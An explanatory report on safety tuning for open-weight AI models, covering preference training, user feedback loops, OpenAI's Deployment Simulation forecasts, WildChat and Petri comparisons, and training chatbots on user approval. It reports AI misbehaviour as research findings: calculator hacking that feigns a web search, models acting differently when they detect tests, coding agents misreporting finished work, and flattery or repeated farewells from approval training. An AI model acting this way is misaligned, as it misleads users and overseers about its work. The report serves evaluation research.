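# Whether open-weight AI ecosystems can sustain safety tuning without deployment-scale feedback

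## What is safety tuning, and which open developers lack feedback from users?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A few developers also publish the training data, code and recipe, which makes the model fully open. People can use a closed model only through its developer's product or interface, or through licensed hosts. Safety tuning is training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and behave honestly. Developers of both open and closed models do it after pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on huge collections of writing.

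Safety tuning depends on evidence about what a model gets wrong. A company with a popular chatbot gets this evidence from deployment-scale feedback: conversation logs, ratings, abuse flags and incident reports from large numbers of users. A developer who only publishes weights may see very little of this feedback, because the conversations take place on other people's computers. Some open developers run large products of their own, however, so not all of them lack it.

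### From example answers to a trained model

Some requests are near the border between harmless and harmful, such as asking how much paracetamol an adult can take in one day. Most people who ask have a headache or a fever, but a few may be thinking of an overdose. A good answer gives the limit printed on the packet, warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and tells the reader to ring a poisons line if someone has already taken too much. Refusing to answer would be an over-refusal, because it turns away a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. The opposite failure would be to give only the figures to someone who has just written that they want to die.

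A pretrained model has no settled way of handling this, because it simply continues the text, perhaps with a leaflet, a forum quarrel or another question. The standard remedy goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For the paracetamol question, a contractor would write something like the good answer above, and training would make those words more likely.

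In the second stage, the model produces several answers to one prompt and a labeller ranks them. The InstructGPT team did this for about 33,000 prompts. Records of which answer a judge preferred are called preference data. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on these methods, explains that developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so one that gives the packet limit but leaves out the cold remedies still ranks above a refusal.

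Nobody can judge every answer a model will ever give, so the third stage trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the careful paracetamol answer scores 2.0 and the refusal 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that 82 judges in 100 would pick the careful answer. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty of −log P, which is 0.20 if the reward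 model gave 82% to the answer the labeller chose and 1.70 if it gave that answer 18%.

A single score is a crude summary because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, it combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone and length with the annotators' psychology and culture. If annotators reward caution slightly too much, the model learns to refuse questions about something as common as a headache instead of answering them carefully.

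In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards high scores. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, E an average over many of both, π_θ the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers it learned from. If it happened to overrate warnings, an unchecked model might bury the paracetamol limit under ten of them.

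This last stage is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their starting point was that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

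r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling term. Nobody can afford to compute Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

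- x is the prompt, y_w the answer the judge preferred and y_l the one the judge rejected.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it.
- β, as before, controls how closely the new model stays to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, and E averages over all the comparisons in the dataset.

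Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the careful answer and halves the probability of the refusal. The bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get larger updates.

Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the method's loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so training can lower it while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. This matters for safety because the lost probability moves to other answers, which labellers may never have compared.

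DPO made this kind of training much more accessible. According to Lambert, many groups were struggling in May 2023 to reproduce OpenAI's pipeline openly, and most of the models they called aligned had only been through the first stage. By that autumn they had found data and settings that worked, and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed. The data is harder to copy than the method. Neither Bradley–Terry nor DPO determines which prompts go into the dataset, and if it contains no questions about doses, a model can learn about them from it only by analogy.

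Ouyang and colleagues took most of InstructGPT's prompts from people who were trying earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experiments. They kept at most 200 prompts per user, removed personal details from the training set, and left out prompts from customers' finished applications. For the first version, they had to ask contractors to write prompts because people seldom typed instructions into plain GPT-3. A developer therefore needs a usable assistant before it can collect realistic requests from users.

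Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, so each new generation needs new ones. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The buyer can expect to throw out much of the early data. Many new teams skip human data and use judgements written by AI models instead.

### The feedback loop of a hosted product

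Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot the paracetamol question and gets a poor answer. The provider first logs the exchange. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may use a chat if the user has allowed it or submitted the chat as feedback. It may also use chats flagged for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team relies on.

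A thumbs-down gives the developer more than the rating itself. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation once a user rates a response, even if the user has opted out of training. ChatGPT has also asked users who request a second answer whether it was better, worse or the same as the first, and their replies amount to preference pairs from unpaid raters.

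User ratings are a poor way to detect harm, though. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written comments. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve performance, and social or ethical concern was the least common listed motive. The sample was young and keen on AI, and does not represent ChatGPT's users then or now. Still, there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because the person a dangerous answer puts at risk may be satisfied with it. Training on approval also has risks, and thumbs data probably helped make an April 2025 update of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

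A company has to search its logs to find dangerous conversations, which are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million at that time, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people.

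Rare cases are also laborious to find. At a rate of 0.05%, a million messages contain 500 of them. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages would return 450 real cases and almost 10,000 false alarms, which somebody must sort. OpenAI permits a limited number of staff and contractors to read user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

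For the 2025 update, the company also brought in more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated the model's replies and advised on what a good reply should do. A clinician's answer can serve as an example for fine-tuning, and a rating can be used in a comparison or a test. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any training signal drawn from their judgments.

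Developers also use real conversations to test their next models. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a set representative of difficult production conversations, built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI tests its voice models on recordings that people agreed to share and on synthetic prompts generated from its safety policies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), synthetic prompts reach rare cases that logs may underrepresent, while real users bring longer histories, ambiguous circumstances and persistent attempts to steer the model. Good results on the synthetic prompts may not carry over to real users.

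Before a release, a company may give the candidate model to a small share of users and compare their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. It measures again after the release. OpenAI estimated that the 2025 update, together with other new safeguards, cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% in live traffic. In a separate test on 630 difficult examples, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Both results show improvement, but OpenAI defined the standard and measured itself against it. It also changed the training, the routing of sensitive conversations and the product at about the same time, and reported no version built without user data, so the figures cannot show how much the logs contributed.

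### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Two kinds of safeguard can apply to the paracetamol question. A model-level safeguard is safe behaviour trained into the weights, such as giving the packet limit with a warning, or addressing the person's state of mind when they mention wanting to die. Every downloaded copy includes it. A system-level safeguard is added around the model, such as a classifier, monitoring or an account ban, and works only where the operator runs it.

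OpenAI's voice service has several of the second kind. OpenAI says that when its checks detect unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI also uses safety summaries to carry relevant context from earlier conversations into later ones. For example, someone who wrote about despair on Monday may ask on Tuesday only for the maximum dose of a painkiller, a message that isn't alarming on its own. A downloaded model has no memory of earlier conversations unless whoever runs it builds one, and most people running a model on a laptop have little reason to.

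A hosted product may behave safely because of its weights, the safeguards around them, or both. OpenAI switched off system-level safeguards for its tests on difficult production conversations so that the scores would measure only the model. This makes them fairer to compare with a downloaded model's scores.

Hosting also lets a company repair its mistakes. OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering update to ChatGPT on a Friday in April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had led the company to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer of downloadable weights can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the copies people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that people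 can strip the built-in safeguards from such a model by further training at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

### Which open developers have users

It is tempting to assume that an open developer is a developer without users. For several of the most important ones this is false.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Meta and OpenAI all release weights and also run large products of their own. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, is the clearest case. These firms can collect logs and ratings from a hosted assistant and use them to tune the weights they give away. DeepSeek is also popular on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one interface. On 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly text requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Those requests come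 mostly from software, so they don't show much about how many people use DeepSeek's own chatbot.

Having feedback from users does not mean a developer will act on it. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta had plenty of users, so if its models had weak safeguards, a lack of feedback would be a poor explanation.

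NVIDIA belongs to a different group, companies that release weights but have little consumer use of their own. It can pay for human judgement instead, and Lambert describes its HelpSteer collections as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. Paid judgement only partly replaces feedback from users. Annotators give opinions about a given set of prompts, but those opinions alone cannot show what people in distress type or how they rephrase a question after a refusal.

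Non-profit and public projects have the least user feedback and the fewest resources. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, gets some feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its public playground. A Swiss public consortium trained Apertus, a national model, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

Projects like these need many users to measure whether a rare failure has become rarer. If a public demo had 10,000 weekly users and OpenAI's rates held there, which they may well not, about 15 people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the model mishandled one in ten of those conversations, the project would see one or two failures a week. A fix as effective as the one OpenAI reported would reduce that to about one every two weeks, and the staff would need months to tell the improvement from chance. They could still read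 every one of those conversations and learn from them.

### Who holds the logs

Even a developer with a large product sees only part of how its open-weight models are used. Once the weights are public, other people and companies can run the models on computers they control, and the developer doesn't receive those conversations.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the conversation | What reaches the developer |
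|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chat product | The developer | Logs, ratings and flags, within the privacy terms and the user's settings |
| The developer's own interface for businesses and programmers | The developer | Depends on the contract |
| Another company's servers | The host | Nothing, unless the host or its customer passes it on |
| A private machine | The person or organisation running it | Nothing, unless someone reports a problem |

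The second row also applies to closed developers. OpenAI does not use data from its business products or its API to improve its models unless organisations choose to share it. A closed company therefore has less feedback available for training than its total traffic suggests.

Usage studies show that much of the activity around open models could fall in the lower rows. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. But a request for an open-weight model can go to the developer's own servers or to another host, so the ranking does not show how many conversations the developer received. It also covers only traffic routed through OpenRouter, which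 leaves out chat apps, direct connections to a host and models run on private machines.

Such rankings measure popularity, not whether a model handled the paracetamol question well. Download counts are even less informative, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that monitoring misuse after release is difficult. Özcan and colleagues report that, for open-weight models, the code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

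## How well can public conversations stand in for a company's own traffic?

Open-weight developers who don't receive their users' conversations can test new models on public ones. WildChat, for example, holds about a million chats that people agreed to share. Outsiders cannot easily check whether such a test predicts what happens in real use, because they would need private logs for comparison. OpenAI researchers made this comparison using the company's logs and published it in June 2026.

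It was part of a study of Deployment Simulation, which forecasts a new model's failures by replaying old conversations with it before release. The researchers measured how accurate the forecasts were but did not report training a model on the failures they found. The study is therefore evidence of how well a developer can detect problems, but doesn't show how well it can fix them.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

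Suppose OpenAI is about to replace one ChatGPT model with another and wants to know how often the new one will mishandle questions about self-harm. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to and including each message, and delete whatever came after it.
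2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle the grading instructions for each kind of failure, then count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, programmers' traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so their failure rates apply only to the remaining conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to inventing the results of a web search.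 Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

OpenAI calls its existing test on difficult production conversations Challenging Prompts, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues used Challenging Prompts and Deployment Simulation to predict whether each kind of failure would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change from zero, while the real rate moved, in one case from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. Across all 27 cases, including those where the rate changed little, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging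 Prompts in 16.

Before looking at the results, the team registered the hypothesis that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming that every failure stayed as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average error was no lower (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely moved, which made "no change" a good guess. The replays were closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which failures are about to change. The team had also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts to use a better simulation after the model came out, but before any of its members had looked at the outcomes.

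OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setup and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect replica the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. An open-weight developer would find these differences harder to remove, because each host gives the model its own tools and instructions and there is no single live product to copy.

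Replays can also reveal failures that nobody thought to write a test for. The researchers established in hindsight that their automatic search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Replays are also more realistic than handwritten tests, which matters because models often notice that they are taking a test and may behave better when they do. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each conventional test set.

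### WildChat in place of private logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, in exchange for their transcripts. They hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and demonstrations. Visitors needed no account but had to consent to the collection and release of their conversations before starting. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. It used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details.

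WildChat's users were not representative of chatbot users in general. Ai2, which hosts the collection, notes that the site mostly attracts developers and others who work in IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration. Some of this bias is useful for safety testing, because testers need unpleasant requests to see how a model handles them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, compared with 0.5% in Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers.

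Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat conversations could replace OpenAI's own logs for forecasting how often a model will fail after release. They drew 100,000 conversations at random, whereas other researchers have picked out difficult prompts to build safety tests. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in every conversation, then compared the failure rates with those in real traffic after release. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an average error would put the forecast at about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and about 18 or 6 with the private logs.

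Private logs were clearly better, but the public chats did well considering they were two or three years out of date. They were less useful for choosing between models. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. I would be reluctant to rely on that accuracy for a release decision, which is what a small developer faces when comparing two versions of its own model.

 

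Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give different figures for the same test. They graded 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with self-harm, and 8 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, which is a factor of about 11. That figure covers nearly the whole spread of forecasts, while 2.44 is an average, so the two are not directly comparable. They also put the WildChat errors at 1.86 times those from private logs, while the paper's averages imply a ratio of about 1.4. They say some of their numbers differ because they added o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three models.

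The same OpenAI grader labelled both the forecasts and the outcomes, so if it consistently overlooked some kind of bad advice, the forecast would still look accurate. The close match therefore shows that WildChat brings out much the same graded behaviour as real traffic, but a clinician might grade the replies differently. The researchers also kept the live service's safeguards running in both measurements. An open-weight developer who repeats the test on bare weights will learn only about the model-level safeguards.

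The check also covered only OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether it predicts failures as well for other developers. Open-weight developers have one advantage over outside auditors of closed models because they can read all of their own model's reasoning. Graders often need this reasoning to tell whether a response was intentionally deceptive, and companies usually keep the raw reasoning private. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

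### Agents and the match with Petri

WildChat's forecasts were worst for failures connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their categories in this group, including lying about tools, promising to work in the background and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all misaligned behaviour, though a few very large errors may explain it. The finding that forecasts were worse for agentic failures is more credible than the size of the gap, because errors were also significantly larger on a second measure that allows for chance in rare events.

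The old chats contain little that resembles agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were just a single greeting. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, so old prompts can sometimes reveal new behavior. But the comparison used real traffic from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The errors could be even larger for a model that spends hours editing files.

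Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a test that uses no real conversations. Anthropic released Petri as an open-source tool in October 2025. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates the tools, steering the model under test through a scenario such as an opportunity to deceive someone. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. The version in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each with two auditors and three judges. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

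Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, then compared the results with the Petri scores in Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Eleven models appeared in both sets, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean an identical order.

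This is surprisingly close for two such different tests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to the high-stakes situations Petri simulates. If so, a developer could learn something about dangerous behaviour from everyday chats. The more cautious explanation is that ordinary failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, account for much of Petri's overall score. In that case both tests measure general quality, and neither ranking shows much about rare, serious failures.

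Release dates may also explain some of the match, because newer models tended to do better on both tests. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it might have favoured replies from other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll got almost the same ranking with a different judge, o3, but OpenAI made that model too.

### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case is

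1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

Sheahan and Carroll had 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations would appear in three of them on average (np = 3), so they had a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of seeing it at least once. A developer with 5,000 conversations would have only a 14% chance, because np is 0.15. For that developer, the chance reaches 95% only if the failure occurs in at least 0.06% of conversations, which is 20 times as often.

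The rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in real traffic give an idea of what the smaller developer would miss:

| Failure | Cases per 100,000 replies | Chance of at least one case in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | Over 99.9% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 96% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 86% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 55% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 17% |

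Of the 20 kinds of failure, 14 occurred in fewer than 0.06% of replies. A developer with 5,000 conversations would almost certainly find invented facts in its model's replies, but would have an 83% chance of seeing no unsafe reply about self-harm. It might then wrongly conclude that the model never gave one.

Finding one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. If a sample of 100,000 should contain about four cases, it could easily contain one or eight by chance. Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for new kinds of failure, requiring at least ten cases. They needed about 700,000 conversations to be confident of finding ten cases of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies. False alarms can also outnumber real cases, as they can in a search of private logs.

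For rare failures, a large public collection can be more useful than a small private one. A project with 5,000 conversations of its own can hardly tell whether a failure occurs once or ten times in 100,000 replies. If WildChat worked as well for the project's model as it did for OpenAI's, 100,000 public chats would usually be enough to estimate the failure rate within a factor of about three. The project's own conversations would still be the better guide to common failures, since they come from its users.

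A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays, whether the conversations are public or come from a company's own traffic, so developers still need red teaming to look for it directly. Even when replays find failures, they may find too few to train on. Four bad replies about self-harm can alert a developer to a problem, but the developer would need many more examples to teach the model a better response. OpenAI says it has used Deployment Simulation to guide fixes during development, but it hasn't reported how much safer the models became.

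### Newer conversations and agent logs

A larger version of the collection, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but the extra data is less useful than its size suggests. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that the later data included many near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, which appeared to come from automated programs. Their main analysis excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. They compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users behaved most like Copilot's heaviest users. Towards the end of the period they studied, simple factual questions made up about 17% of WildChat conversations, against 49% for Copilot.

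Some of that gap is expected, because Copilot is tied to a search engine. Still, a skewed mix of users could produce errors as large as those OpenAI found. If a failure arises only in creative writing, and creative writing's share of WildChat is three times its share of a developer's real traffic, the forecast will be three times too high. A developer that knew roughly what its users did could correct for this by giving overrepresented kinds of conversation less weight.

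Public records of agents at work are growing faster, at least for programming. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. The collection is still growing, but its users are early adopters who chose to share. They correct, reject or interrupt the agent in about half of all turns.

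Such logs contain some of the failures that WildChat predicted badly. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, drawn from part of SWE-chat and other public session histories, for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. They could count only the failures that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat, so their figures leave out false reports that the developer believed.

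The largest collection, *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), comes from public projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It covers 635,886 agent sessions between May 2025 and September 2026, including the prompts, the agent's reasoning and every tool it used. GitHub already shows these logs to anyone, so the researchers did not need developers to opt in. They also kept sessions that ended in failure. But nearly all the sessions used GitHub's own Copilot agent. Claude models ran at least 56% of them and GPT models 17.5%, while Kimi, a Chinese open-weight family, ran 0.1% or less. An open-weight developer can learn from *AgentLogs* what people ask of agents, but very little about how its own model fails.

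Replaying an agent's sessions is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since. Working with about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judging model chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

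Outside researchers could reproduce part of this setup, since public projects keep old versions of their code, but they would have more trouble checking the results. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft researchers have studied 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but published only aggregate figures. Without private logs like these for comparison, a developer cannot tell whether a forecast from AgentLogs is wrong by a factor of two or twenty.

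## Does training on users' reactions make models safer?

A company can use feedback from its product in two ways. It can look for failures, as OpenAI does when it forecasts them from old logs, and then decide for itself what the model should have done. Or it can train the model to earn more approval from users, which lets their reactions determine what counts as a good answer. Companies that have tried the second approach report that approval rose, but their results give little reason to think it makes models safer.

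### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more of these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

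Users give a heart to a single answer, so there is no rejected alternative to compare it with. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart, given up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so they selected examples until 100,000 of the million in the training set had one. The classifier predicted approval well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

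It also learned to give refusals lower scores, even when they were correct, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering out such examples barely helped. The team left them in and relied on a separate safety score to counteract their effect.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and the safety score at 0.3 in all three, and varied the weight on hearts between versions (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The researchers measured hearts and farewells in this live test, and the other quantities on fixed sets of prompts.

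| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million answers to about 1,280. Some of those hearts came from saying goodbye, because people often give a heart as a conversation ends. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That could matter for safety, because asking how someone is feeling may reveal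 that a person who wants to know the maximum dose of paracetamol is thinking of overdosing.

Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the training maintained safety, but later acknowledge that safety got slightly worse. This is weak evidence of harm, because they give no margin of error for the violation rates and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise those rates further. But the results are no evidence of a benefit either, and the safety score was meant to prevent this kind of decline.

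### Why approval is a poor measure

Another Meta team reached a more cautious view of the same kind of data. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was engagement, so they had every reason to reward whatever users liked. They trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user would carry on talking within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because of four biases:

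- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and reward the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and farewells are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier can do well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.
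- The classifier gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

A failed release added to the team's doubts. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor when scored by a reward model trained on conversations from the product, whereas successful versions usually won between 50% and 65%. It won only 43.7% when scored by a second reward model, trained on internal conversations. In the live test, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers the first reward model could not score reliably, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

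Nie and colleagues still use predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only to help rank answers that existing models have written. The highest-ranked answers become examples for fine-tuning. The main reward comes from the preferences of trained annotators. Ranking is safer than reinforcement learning because the model has less opportunity to discover new ways of raising the score.

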